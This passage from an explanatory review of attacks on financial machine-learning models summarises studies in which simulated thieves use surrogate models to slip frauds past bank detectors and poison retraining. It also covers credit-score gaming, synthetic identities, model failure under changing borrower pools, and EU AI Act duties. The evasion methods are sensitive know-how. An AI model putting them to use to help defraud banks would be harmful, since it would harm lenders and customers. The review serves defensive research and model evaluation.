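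Generated rows can be informative even when they break a rule. Stoian and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and decision trees, on generated rows and tested them on real ones. This resembles the poisoning test above, but it was not intended as an attack. With TVAE's rows, the classifiers' average AUC was 0.63 on the Lending Club loans and 0.75 on the credit lines. With WGAN's loans, all of which broke a rule, the average AUC was still 0.62.

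These are true AUCs, and they show how much a score at a fixed threshold can miss. The classifiers trained on TVAE's loans ranked real borrowers better than chance but classified them poorly, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.19. The models that Reddy and colleagues poisoned may have had the same problem, in which case moving the threshold would have recovered part of their performance.

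A firm might notice that someone has replaced all its data. Stoian and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell generated rows from real ones. For TVAE, the hardest of the five generators to detect, the classifiers' AUC averaged 0.89 across six datasets. Training them requires examples of the generator's output, which a bank facing an unknown attacker would lack. Checking rows against the feasibility rules requires no such examples, but on the loan data it would have caught only about one in 25 of TVAE's rows.

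## Replays of banks' own transaction records

The experiments described so far mostly use fixed tables of independent rows. A bank's fraud model, however, scores payments as they arrive, based partly on the customer's earlier activity. Researchers with access to real records can replay them in order, insert simulated frauds and add up the money in the frauds that the model misses.

### What a payment model sees

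A transfer reaches the bank with only a few facts attached, such as the amount, the time, the payee's account and the internet connection it came from. The bank's software then derives features from the account's history, such as the number of transfers in the past day or the total sent in the past 30 days.

Suppose a customer has made four transfers in the past 30 days, of €100, €200, €300 and €400. A thief with access to the account then sends €900 to a new payee. The model's inputs include the amount of €900, a 30-day count of five, a 30-day total of €1,900 and a gap of €650 between this transfer and the customer's previous average. The thief chose the amount and timing of the transfer, but the count, total and gap also depend on the customer's earlier transfers. An attack designed for a fixed table might lower the 30-day total to €500 and leave the amount at €900, which is impossible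 because the total includes that transfer.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tried evasion attacks on derived features to see how well they would work in theory. A gradient attack got 99.3% of its altered frauds past a neural network, but only 16.1% of them also got past a random forest trained on the same data. The changes were large, and a thief would still have had to find real payments that produced the altered feature values.

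Timing also matters because a bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer complains, and until then the payment is labelled genuine. If the €900 transfer passes, the customer's average rises from €250 to €380. A second transfer of €900 then exceeds the average by only €520, and the payee is no longer new, so the second fraud looks more normal than the first even if the bank has not retrained its model. If the bank retrains before the complaint, the missed fraud enters the training data as a genuine payment and also acts as label poisoning.

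### A thief who chooses the amount and the time

Carminati and colleagues used two sets of online transfers from a large banking group. One holds 548,833 transfers from 2012–13 and the other 470,801 from October 2014 to February 2015, each from more than 50,000 customers. The frauds had been removed from both, so the researchers added artificial ones, about 1% of the total, modelled on known schemes that use phishing or malware. They trained six detectors on the transfers from October to January and replayed the attacks in the February data.

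The simulated thief controls a customer's account and can read its past month of transfers. The thief fixes an amount, lists possible times based on the victim's past activity, and computes the derived features each candidate transfer would have. A surrogate model, here a random forest, then classifies the candidates, and the thief submits only those classified as legitimate.

The experiment gives the thief one of four levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the thief trains the surrogate on the older records and guesses which derived features the bank uses. At the two middle levels, the thief has either the bank's training data or its list of features. With full knowledge, the surrogate is an exact copy of the detector.

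Each detector flags the 1% of transfers with the highest risk scores, about as many as a bank's staff can check. The table gives results for a thief who plans five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts. Unless marked otherwise, the results assume the thief has the lowest level of knowledge.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary artificial frauds | Submitted frauds that passed | Victims with at least one fraud flagged | Money taken | Money taken with full knowledge |
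|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| XGBoost | 94% | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Neural network | 87% | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
| Active learning | 90% | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Banksealer | 12% | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

The active-learning system combines an anomaly detector with a random forest that learns from analysts' feedback. Banksealer, which the bank itself used, compares each transfer with profiles of past behaviour.

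A thief without full knowledge stole the least money when the bank used the random forest, even though the surrogate was also a random forest, which should have helped the thief. The thief stole the most against logistic regression, but that model already missed 54% of ordinary frauds. The attack raised its miss rate to 98%, a smaller increase than the random forest's, which rose from 4% to 62%. Banksealer caught a larger share of the attacks than of ordinary frauds, perhaps because transfers of €15,000 stand out.

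Extra knowledge short of a full copy of the bank's model hardly helped the thief. Against the random forest, 62% of submitted frauds went undetected when the thief knew the least, 59% when the thief had the bank's data, and 65% when the thief knew which features the bank used.

A thief with full knowledge of the detector tests each fraud on a copy first, so every fraud submitted passes. The share of planned frauds that the thief could submit is therefore more informative, and it was 32% against the random forest and 97% against logistic regression. Carminati and colleagues treat the money taken with full knowledge as an upper limit on the bank's losses, but their own figures contradict this. Against three of the six detectors, the thief with the least knowledge took more, because that thief submitted risky payments that a thief with full knowledge would have held back, and many of them passed.

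They also tested 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts and ten transfers of €10,000 from each of 160 accounts. They conclude that making few, large transfers yields the most money. The three plans had targets of €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, so the sums taken are not directly comparable. The conclusion still holds for the random forest, where the money taken was 16%, 17% and 34% of the respective targets.

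The share of frauds that passed is a poor measure of how much money was stolen. In the plan with 20 small transfers, an average of 63% of each victim's submitted frauds passed the random forest, but the €650,000 taken corresponds to 260 of about 936 submitted transfers, or 28%. The average gives every victim equal weight, so the detector probably caught a larger share of the frauds on the accounts where the thief submitted most.

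### When the bank retrains on frauds it missed

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, extended the attack over eight weeks, during which the bank retrains its model every week or every two weeks. They used nearly the same records, with about 600 real frauds and some 4,200 artificial ones added to the later set. Each simulation targets 30 customers and repeats four steps:

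1. The thief studies the victims' past transfers and drafts frauds with similar amounts and times.
2. A surrogate, here XGBoost trained on the older records, checks each draft. If it rejects one, the attack lowers the amount and tries again, or gives up when the sum is no longer worth stealing.
3. The bank's detector judges the drafts that the surrogate passed. If it flags one, the bank protects that customer and the attack on the account ends. If it does not, the fraud enters the training data labelled as genuine.
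4. The bank retrains, and the thief returns with more and larger transfers.

Unlike in a label-flipping experiment, the bank itself assigns the wrong label.

The table gives the average amount stolen per simulation, in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks. In each pair, the first figure is for the ordinary model and the second for the same type of model with the proposed defence. "Partial knowledge" means the thief knows the bank's features and retraining schedule.

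| Detector | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256, 63 | 316, 87 | 673, 295 |
| Random forest | 55, 4 | 81, 14 | 294, 89 |
| XGBoost | 187, 1 | 158, 0 | 424, 102 |
| Neural network | 267, 114 | 276, 97 | 502, 326 |
| Support vector machine | 291, 25 | 251, 36 | 920, 247 |
| Active learning | 53, 49 | 57, 25 | 274, 207 |

Without the defence, logistic regression and the support vector machine, both linear models here, lost the most to a thief with full knowledge. Paladini and colleagues attribute the heavy losses of these two models and the neural network to their being "shallower".

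Their detectors' alarm rates may also explain the differences in losses. Unlike Carminati and colleagues, they did not make every detector flag the same share of transfers. The active-learning system flagged 9.4% of genuine transfers and the random forest 7.3%, followed by XGBoost (5.0%), logistic regression (4.9%), the neural network (4.6%) and the support vector machine (4.4%). Losses to a thief without knowledge rise in the same order. A detector that flags more transfers overall will also stop more attacks, so these results can't separate the effect of the model type from that of the threshold.

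Even the best ordinary detectors stopped most attacks too late to prevent a loss. Averaged over the thief's three strategies, the random forest eventually protected 89% of the victims of a thief without knowledge, and logistic regression protected 63%. The amount stolen is a better measure here than the share of victims protected, because it also includes what the thief took before the first alarm.

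It is less clear how much of the harm comes from poisoning. In the runs without full knowledge and without the defence, only about 55 to 115 frauds entered a dataset of some 476,000 transfers. These few frauds may have shifted the decision boundary, especially because the bank gives recent transfers more weight. But they also entered the victims' histories, where they made later frauds look normal without any change to the model. The thief planned to steal more in each round, so the growing sums do not prove that the boundary moved.

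Paladini and colleagues report no attack on a model that the bank never retrains, which would separate the effect of retraining from that of the histories. They compared weekly with fortnightly retraining and found no substantial difference overall, which suggests that the histories may matter more. The exception was the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses.

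### Training on altered copies of genuine transfers

The defence prepares the model for frauds that imitate a customer's normal spending. At each retraining, the bank picks genuine transfers at random and alters the details that a thief would find hard to copy. In one example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account on an October evening and confirms it by text message. The altered version keeps the customer, amount and time, but sends the money to a Spanish account over a different network, without confirmation by text message. The bank computes the derived features and checks whether its current model would let the altered transfer through. If so, the bank labels the altered version as fraud and substitutes it for the original in the training data.

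This worked best for XGBoost, where thieves without full knowledge stole almost nothing. With logistic regression, losses fell by about three quarters at the two lower levels of knowledge and by 56% under full knowledge. The full-knowledge test is fair in an important respect, because the thief has a copy of the newly trained model and searches for frauds that pass it.

The gains were uneven, and in one setting the active-learning system lost 32% more with the defence than without it. The defence mainly stops a thief's first attempts, and Paladini and colleagues found it much less effective once a fraud had entered the customer's history. Two existing defences did little in the same simulations. Filtering out unusual transfers before training brought no consistent benefit, because these frauds are designed to look normal. Adversarial training with FGSM increased the neural network's losses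 to a thief with no knowledge by 13% and reduced them by only 4% to 6% at the other knowledge levels.

The drawback is a rise in false alarms of 13% to 83%, depending on the model. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 genuine transfers a month and its model wrongly flags 5% of them. Its 5,000 false alarms would become 5,650 at the low end of that range and 9,150 at the high end. If its staff can check only 1% of transfers, as Carminati and colleagues assume, even the ordinary model produces five times as many false alarms as they can handle.

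The defence also closely fits the simulated thief, who uses a different connection from the customer's. The altered transfers train the model to detect this difference. Malware that hijacks a transfer on the customer's own device would leave the connection unchanged. Paladini and colleagues include such hijackings among their ordinary frauds, but not among the attacks they use to test the defence.

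### Carrying a change from the payment to its features

Recomputing derived features for every trial change is slow when a search may try hundreds of changes per payment. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* speeds this up for a card-fraud model with about 250 features. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card's total for the past hour is $1,200 and the attack lowers the current payment from $100 to $50, the new total is $1,150.

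Changing the time of a payment is harder, because different payments then fall within the hour. For features based on many payments, such as a large shop's monthly sales count, the researchers look up the average value at the new time. For features based on few payments, such as the count for one card, they train regression models to predict the new value. Dropping the features that these models predicted badly did not noticeably weaken the fraud detector.

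The data cover about 180 million card transactions from a payment processor, and the experiments use the 34 million made without the card present, mostly online. After interviewing experts, the researchers gave each change a cost on a scale where all changes together cost 100. Disguising the network costs 3, disguising the location 4, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different stolen card 49. Switching cards is effective because it resets the counts and totals linked to the old card. Random search reversed the model's decision for about 20% to 80% of the frauds it attacked, depending on the size of the budget.

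The researchers scored the LightGBM model with a form of AUC that covers only thresholds at which the model flags at most 1% of genuine payments. Moderate attacks lowered this score by about 30%, and the strongest reduced the model to random guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4% to 7% from 0.42. The researchers generated new attacks against each trained model, but the gains still depend on estimated features, and each attack changes one payment without tracking how that change affects the next payment.

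### Other versions of the bank attack

Two master's theses from the Politecnico di Milano, which also produced the bank studies, test variations of the attack using the same bank's data. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022) lets the thief imitate more of a payment, including the customer's usual connection and habit of confirming by text message. The thief's surrogate model combines 20 LightGBM models, each trained on a different random sample.

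With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, this thief took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 customers through domestic transfers. An earlier version of Paladini and colleagues' attack had taken at most €750,000 from 30 customers, so the highest average per victim rose from €25,000 to about €167,000. Ventura's thief took only €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which the detectors treat as more suspicious. The reported total therefore depends heavily on which customers the researchers choose as victims.

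*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023) compared nine ways of generating the frauds. Some, such as FGSM, follow the gradient of a surrogate model, and others use only its outputs. When a thief without knowledge of the bank's model attacked XGBoost with the most aggressive strategy, FGSM stole about €343,000, compared with €3.8 million for the earlier version of Paladini and colleagues' attack. Yet the detector almost never caught the FGSM frauds. Gradient attacks need a surrogate with a gradient, so Biarese gave them a neural network, which raised over 13 times as many false alarms as the XGBoost surrogate used for the other attacks. The neural network rejected most draft frauds, and the few it accepted were very unlikely to be caught. FGSM would therefore rank near the top by the share of submitted frauds that passed, but near the bottom by money stolen.

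The ranking of the three detectors also reversed. Averaged over the three strategies, the earlier attack took €3.3 million when the detector was a random forest, €2.7 million when it was XGBoost and €0.7 million when it was logistic regression. In Paladini and colleagues' experiments without the defence, losses among these three were highest with logistic regression and lowest with the random forest. The data and the attack were largely the same, so the settings of the detectors and surrogates may matter more than the type of model.

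### Real customers and simulated thieves

The bank's private records make these experiments more realistic than public files do because they keep each customer's payments in order. Researchers can test whether a thief could produce a given row and what input the model would receive next. With the anonymised card-fraud file, nobody can work out how a new payment would change an account's totals.

Outsiders cannot obtain the records, so they can't rerun the attacks or find out why the random forest was the safest detector in one study and the least safe in another. The four bank studies are not independent evidence, because they come from one university and use one bank's transfers from 2012 to 2015. Even the separate dataset given to the thief comes from that bank, which probably makes the thief's surrogate model more accurate than one trained on another bank's customers. Carminati and colleagues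 think a real thief would find it very difficult to obtain a suitable dataset.

The customers' spending is real, but the researchers wrote the rules the thieves follow, and the customers do not react to fraud. In the replays by Carminati and colleagues, someone could lose €75,000 in a month without calling the bank. Paladini and colleagues assume that only the detector's alarm protects a victim, so a missed fraud keeps its "genuine" label until the simulation ends. In practice, a customer's complaint would correct the label, remove the fraud from the customer's history and probably end the attack on that account. The totals also leave out any money the bank recovers, although Paladini and colleagues cite a survey in which banks expected to recover less than a quarter of their fraud losses.

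## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments and bank replays described so far, a program chose every move the attacker made. Real applicants may not know what would improve their score, may not think a change is worth the trouble, or may change for reasons unrelated to the model. A model can also go wrong without any attack, so studies of real behaviour have to separate three causes of bad predictions. The first is deception, where someone puts false information on record. The second is honest adaptation, where someone really changes their behaviour to get a better score, for example by paying down a credit card before applying. The third is a change in the population, where people with a given set of feature values become riskier even though nobody has tried to influence the model.

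### A field experiment in Kenya

The most direct evidence comes from Nairobi, where Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*) paid people according to a model's predictions and watched how they responded. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which score borrowers on the same kind of data. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. The researchers paid cash because financial regulations prevented them from lending.

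In some weeks, participants received the same amount whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single feature, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last stage, a linear model with at most three features predicted a characteristic such as income, and the payment rose with the prediction, up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week. Some participants knew only which characteristic the model predicted. Others also saw the weights and had a calculator that showed what they would earn. One example of a disclosed rule, from the study's online appendix, paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

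The single-feature weeks let the researchers estimate what it costs people to change each feature. They assume that moving a feature by an amount d from its natural level costs

½ · c · d²

so each extra text is more trouble than the one before. If the model pays β per unit, a participant gains most by moving the feature by β/c. The table applies this formula to their estimates of c, in cents.

| Feature, per week | c | Extra units if each earns 1 cent | Cost of ten extra units |
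|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

People tended to find it harder to change features that depend on other people's actions, and complicated features such as how much their number of texts varies from day to day. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their features as someone at the 10th.

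The individual estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, a reward of one cent per text raised the number sent by an estimated 24.5, with a standard error of 16. However, a joint test of all the features in that analysis rejects the hypothesis that nobody responded.

Researchers who model attackers as limited by cost usually have to assume the costs or ask experts about them. The online appendix compares the measured costs with answers to hypothetical survey questions. In the experiment, the measured cost was about 14 times as high for calls made as for texts sent, but in the survey answers it was only 1.4 times as high. A model of income that used the survey's costs would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement predicted with the measured costs. For a model of intelligence, the survey's costs brought no improvement.

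### What people did when they knew the weights

When participants knew only what the model predicted, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour, across all the models, went against the direction that the model rewarded. When participants saw the weights, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though few of these estimates were statistically significant on their own. For example, the income model rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who could not see the weights made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts on average, while those who saw them made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. An attacker who tries to fool a hidden model may therefore do worse than one who does nothing, unless they can test their guesses.

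Disclosing the weights of the standard models raised their typical error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between what the researchers paid a participant and what they would have paid had they known the characteristic. The average covers eight characteristics, three of which are measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person sent in an early week. For income, the characteristic closest to what a lender wants to know, the error rose by only 3.6%, from $3.55 to $3.68, which could easily be chance. The income model also had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income.

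Björkegren and colleagues also trained models that allow for people changing their behaviour in response. An ordinary linear model is fitted by choosing the constant α and weights β that bring α + βx close to the true value. The adjusted model is fitted to bring α + β(x + β/c) close to it instead, because that is what the model will compute once people have responded.

The lasting error in payments comes from differences in how people respond, because a lower constant would correct the payments if everyone responded equally. Suppose a model pays 1 cent per text. Half of the participants have c = 0.05 and send 20 extra texts, and the other half have c = 0.10 and send 10, so their payments rise by 20 cents and 10 cents. Lowering the constant by 15 cents corrects the average but leaves every payment 5 cents too high or too low. If the model pays half a cent per text instead, the extra texts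 fall to 10 and 5, and the error remaining after the average is corrected is 1.25 cents. A smaller weight also uses less of the real information in the feature, so the method has to balance that loss against the smaller error.

The adjusted model for income put almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent but kept most of the weight on calls. Across all eight characteristics, the adjusted models had an error of $4.13 when participants saw the weights, 11% less than the standard models under the same conditions. A firm that plans for disclosure therefore loses less accuracy from it. This matters in the European Union, where data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

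People in the experiment did less damage than the researchers' model of their behavior predicted. Based on the single-feature weeks, that model predicted that the standard models' error would reach $7.78 after disclosure, but the observed error was $4.64. Laboratory attacks that always make the best possible change may similarly overstate what ordinary people do.

The experiment meets the strict definition of evasion, because sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income. It differs from lending in that the researchers invited participants to influence the model, and participants did not have to repay the money or risk prosecution. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), adds that the researchers first introduced everyone to ways of changing each kind of behaviour. The payments were about as large as a typical Kenyan digital loan of the time, but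 far smaller than what a mortgage applicant or card thief could gain.

### Borrowers who adapt and borrowers who lie

Borrowers respond to what they think lenders reward. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, qualifying for a larger digital loan was among the top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile-money account. These borrowers are adapting honestly, and the extra savings may make them safer to lend to.

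American mortgage lenders group credit scores into bands, and a borrower whose score crosses a cut-off can get better terms. Hu, Huang and Simonov found in *Credit Score Doctors* (2020) that people were more likely to buy a house after their score crossed a cut-off. Within four years of the purchase, these buyers were also more likely to become delinquent on their credit accounts than buyers who had stayed in the same band. The effect appeared among borrowers with both good and bad scores, and it continued after the reforms that followed the housing crash.

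This would happen if people pushed their scores just over the cut-off without becoming safer borrowers, but it could also happen without any such effort. Scores fluctuate, and some people who have just crossed a cut-off are at a temporary high. If they buy at that moment because the terms are better, they will on average be riskier than buyers whose scores have been in the band for years. They will have timed their purchases in response to the cut-off without manipulating their scores.

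Builder's *Credit Piggybacking Fraud*, an article in an American trade magazine, describes companies that charge people to become authorised users of a stranger's credit card. After a few weeks, the card's good payment history appears in the customer's credit file. According to the article, the practice was legal in nearly all states. Nothing in the file is false, since the customer really is an authorised user, but the payments don't show how the customer handles debt. The model's inputs therefore improve without any change in the customer's risk.

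Outright lies are harder to study because the researcher has to find them without knowing the truth. Garmaise (2015) looked at the personal assets that mortgage applicants reported. Many more applicants reported a figure just above a round number than just below it, which suggests that some had rounded up. Borrowers just above the round numbers were also more likely to fall behind on their loans. Rounding up is a simple form of evasion against a model that uses reported assets, since applicants need to know only that lenders prefer larger numbers, not how the model works. But the method cannot show who lied, or whether the lie changed a lender's decision.

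### When the borrowers behind the numbers change

A default model can fail badly even if every row of its data is accurate. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a logistic regression to American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, the loan's size relative to the home's value, the interest rate and the type of loan. They then used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

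"The Failure of Models That Predict Failure" attributes the gap between predicted and actual mortgage defaults to a change in what lenders had reason to find out about borrowers. After 2000, lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors. Investors could check a credit score, but not a loan officer's impression that an applicant was about to lose their job, so lenders stopped collecting such information. Interest rates came to depend more on what investors could check. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

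An invented case shows how this can make a model underestimate risk. Of 100 applicants with identical records, 80 have a 5% risk of default and 20 have a 40% risk. A careful loan officer spots the 20 and refuses them, so the default rate in the training data is 5%. When lenders stop checking applicants this carefully, all 100 get loans and 12% default. The model still predicts 5%, although nobody has altered any features or labels.

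Several checks support this account. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and for loans that were large relative to the home's value, where a loan officer's knowledge would have helped most. When Rajan and colleagues trained a model on loans from 1997 and 1998 and tested it on loans from 1999, before loan sales rose sharply, the average error was close to zero. For loans issued in 2006, the original model underestimated the default rate by 25.5 percentage points, and retraining on all loans up to 2005 only reduced the error to 15.1 points. About half of the error remained when they also allowed for changes in house prices.

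Deception may have contributed too. From 2003, the errors were much larger on loans for which borrowers had to document little of their income and assets. Rajan and colleagues take this as a sign that lenders had stopped asking questions, but such loans also make it easier to lie. Their model does not use income, so an applicant who overstated it would add a riskier borrower to the pool without changing the model's inputs. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) put more weight on the lenders' choices, writing that lenders had an incentive to issue loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even if the unreported ones were unfavorable. Issuing loans this way comes close to gaming the model, because the lender selects which loans to submit even though the data reported for each one are true.

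Other studies cast doubt on how much loan sales explain. *Securitization and Mortgage Default* (Elul, 2015) compared privately securitised loans, which are packaged and sold to investors without government backing, with similar loans that were not. Among prime mortgages with adjustable rates, the securitised loans became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. Among subprime mortgages, the group that Rajan and colleagues studied, the securitised loans defaulted less often. Both findings can hold if lenders did not know in advance which loans they would sell and so became careless about all of them.

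In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested logistic regression and random forests on mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016. Both could be very inaccurate on loans from years other than those they were trained on, including after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changing economic conditions, since a given credit score means something different in a recession than when house prices are rising and jobs are secure. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

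These failures make attacks hard to measure, because even a model that misses more than half of defaults may not have been attacked.

### False credit records and tested cards

Some documented frauds closely resemble the laboratory attacks. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying how a digital lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared. This was a query-only attack on a credit model that altered the model's inputs. He used far fewer accounts than the thousands of attempts in some experiments, though the report does not give the number of applications. The unpaid loans may later have entered the lender's training data, but with the correct label.

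A synthetic identity is a borrower who does not exist. In 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme involving more than 7,000 such identities and losses of at least $200 million. According to the prosecutors, the group gave credit bureaus false information to make the invented people look creditworthy, then borrowed as much as possible in their names. The false histories were inputs to whatever models the lenders used. They could also have affected training data, since each identity added a row with an excellent history and a default. Enough of these rows would make a model give less weight to good histories, which would harm honest borrowers without benefiting the fraudsters.

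A borrower who defaulted on a loan can get it deleted from their credit file by falsely claiming that an identity thief took it out. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission sued a credit-repair company, alleging that it filed such claims for its customers. The deletion first affects a model's inputs, because the next lender sees a file without the default. If a firm that builds credit scores takes its outcomes from the same files, the default also disappears from the labels. This would have the effect of a small poisoning attack on the next model, even though the customer wants only a better score.

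Thieves often make a small payment to check whether a stolen card still works, which tests the card more than the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fraud Analytics and the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight* describes something closer to an evasion attack, in which fraudsters try payments of different amounts and study which ones the bank declines. The article is an opinion piece without data, so it cannot show how common this is. It recommends that banks use features that are hard for outsiders to work out, such as how a customer types or moves through a website. This fits the Kenyan finding that complicated features are harder to change. Fraudsters' test payments alter the model's inputs, and undisputed ones can also end up as mislabelled training data.

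### Why deliberate poisoning would be hard to see

In all these cases, the fraudsters wanted money or a better credit file, and any damage to training data was a by-product. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a credit model that a lender was using.

An absence of public reports is weak evidence that lenders' training data has never been poisoned. Loans take months or years to default, so losses from false training data would appear long after the attack. A label that an attacker changed looks the same as a clerical error or an undiscovered fraud. Even if the model's overall performance dropped noticeably, the lender would have many innocent explanations to consider first, including a changing economy. Lenders also keep their data and models private and have little reason to announce that someone has corrupted them.

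Poisoning may also be rare because simpler frauds pay better. An employee who can change the records of past loan outcomes can often approve a false application without waiting for the lender to retrain its model.

Surveys of practitioners cover machine learning in general, with few respondents from any one industry. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. They most often named poisoning as the greatest threat to their business, though this measured worry more than experience. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares researchers' assumptions with 271 practitioners' answers about how their firms use AI. Every type of attack it considered was possible somewhere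 in practice, but research often assumed that attackers had information outsiders seldom have. The Kenyan participants who guessed in the wrong direction show how much difference that information can make.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. According to a summary by Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, these uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, but not detecting financial fraud. Card-fraud models are therefore exempt from the stricter rules, although thieves have more reason to attack them than to attack consumer credit models. Predicting which customers will leave is not on the high-risk list either.

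Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The article covers both poisoning and evasion, since it lists manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not specify how much manipulation a model must withstand or what share of attacks may succeed. A lender could therefore meet very different standards depending on whether it tests against changes to stated income alone or to every feature.

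These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July 2026 moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date; both sources are from law firms. Credit models already in use by then come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so whether the duties cover these models will depend largely on whether regulators count retraining as a significant design change.

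## Comparing attack strength across datasets and model families

European law sets no numerical threshold for how much manipulation a credit model must withstand, and researchers have no common test for it. In early 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four databases and then followed citations to find papers that introduce new evasion attacks on tabular data. The 53 studies they found contain 61 attacks and use 61 datasets. Only five studies focus on finance, while 19 focus on computer security and 24 on tabular data in general. The review does not cover poisoning.

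| What the study considers | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack works | 53 |
| Whether the altered rows are feasible | 44 |
| Whether the dataset suits the threat | 30 |
| Whether the attack beats a defence | 19 |
| Computing time or number of queries | 18 |
| Whether the attack transfers to another model | 15 |
| Whether an altered row looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the correct answer stays the same | 6 |

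Of the 44 studies that consider feasibility, only 13 enforce all three kinds of rule: those on immutable features, permitted values and relations between features. About half of the datasets appear in only one study. Dyrmishi and colleagues name only the overdraft study by Ghamizi and colleagues as measuring success by the bank's losses, although they also review a study by Kireev and colleagues that counted attackers' profits. To judge which attack is stronger or which type of model is safer, readers usually have to compare results from different data, models and budgets.

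### Why a raw drop misleads

When Reddy and colleagues used an autoencoder to rewrite whole datasets, the score of a logistic regression fell by 7 points on churn data and by 37 points on card data. They describe the falls as around 20% on their churn and loan data and around 50% on the other datasets. But the churn model scored only 0.567 before the attack, and guessing scores 0.5, so it had almost nothing to lose. A fairer measure divides the drop by the model's advantage over chance:

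share of advantage lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 0.5)

The table applies it to the wavelet version of their evasion attack.

| Data | Before | After | Drop | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 0.567 | 0.498 | 0.069 | 103% |
| Card data | 0.880 | 0.510 | 0.370 | 97% |

Both models ended up no better than guessing, and the raw drops mainly reflect how good they were at the start.

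The adjusted figure is unreliable when the starting advantage is small. Chance alone could move the churn score after the attack by about 0.009, which is 14 percentage points when divided by an advantage of 0.067. The difference between 103% and 97% is therefore within the range of chance. A result far above 100% occurs when the attack has reversed the ranking. For example, an attack that lowers AUC from 0.90 to 0.07 gives 208%.

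The formula uses 0.5 as the chance level, which is correct for AUC and for the average that Reddy and colleagues report. For PR-AUC, the chance level is the share of positive cases. Recall has no fixed chance level, because a model can catch every default by flagging everybody.

Attacks that remove the same share of a model's advantage can also do different amounts of harm. A fall in AUC from 0.99 to 0.94 removes only 10% of the advantage, but the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly rises from 1% to 6%. Above all, the formula ignores the attack budget, so dividing by the baseline doesn't make attacks with different budgets comparable. Reddy and colleagues let their generator change every feature of every row, whereas PGD removed 10% of a logistic regression's advantage on Lending Club data with limited changes to a few features.

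### What has to stay the same

On Lending Club loans, Niewzwaag and colleagues' PGD attack lowered a transformer's recall of defaulters from 0.759 to 0.656, a success rate of 14% among the defaulters it had caught. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, lowered another transformer's recall on Lending Club loans from 0.695 to 0.079, a success rate of 89%. The two experiments differ in many settings, so the second transformer is not necessarily weaker.

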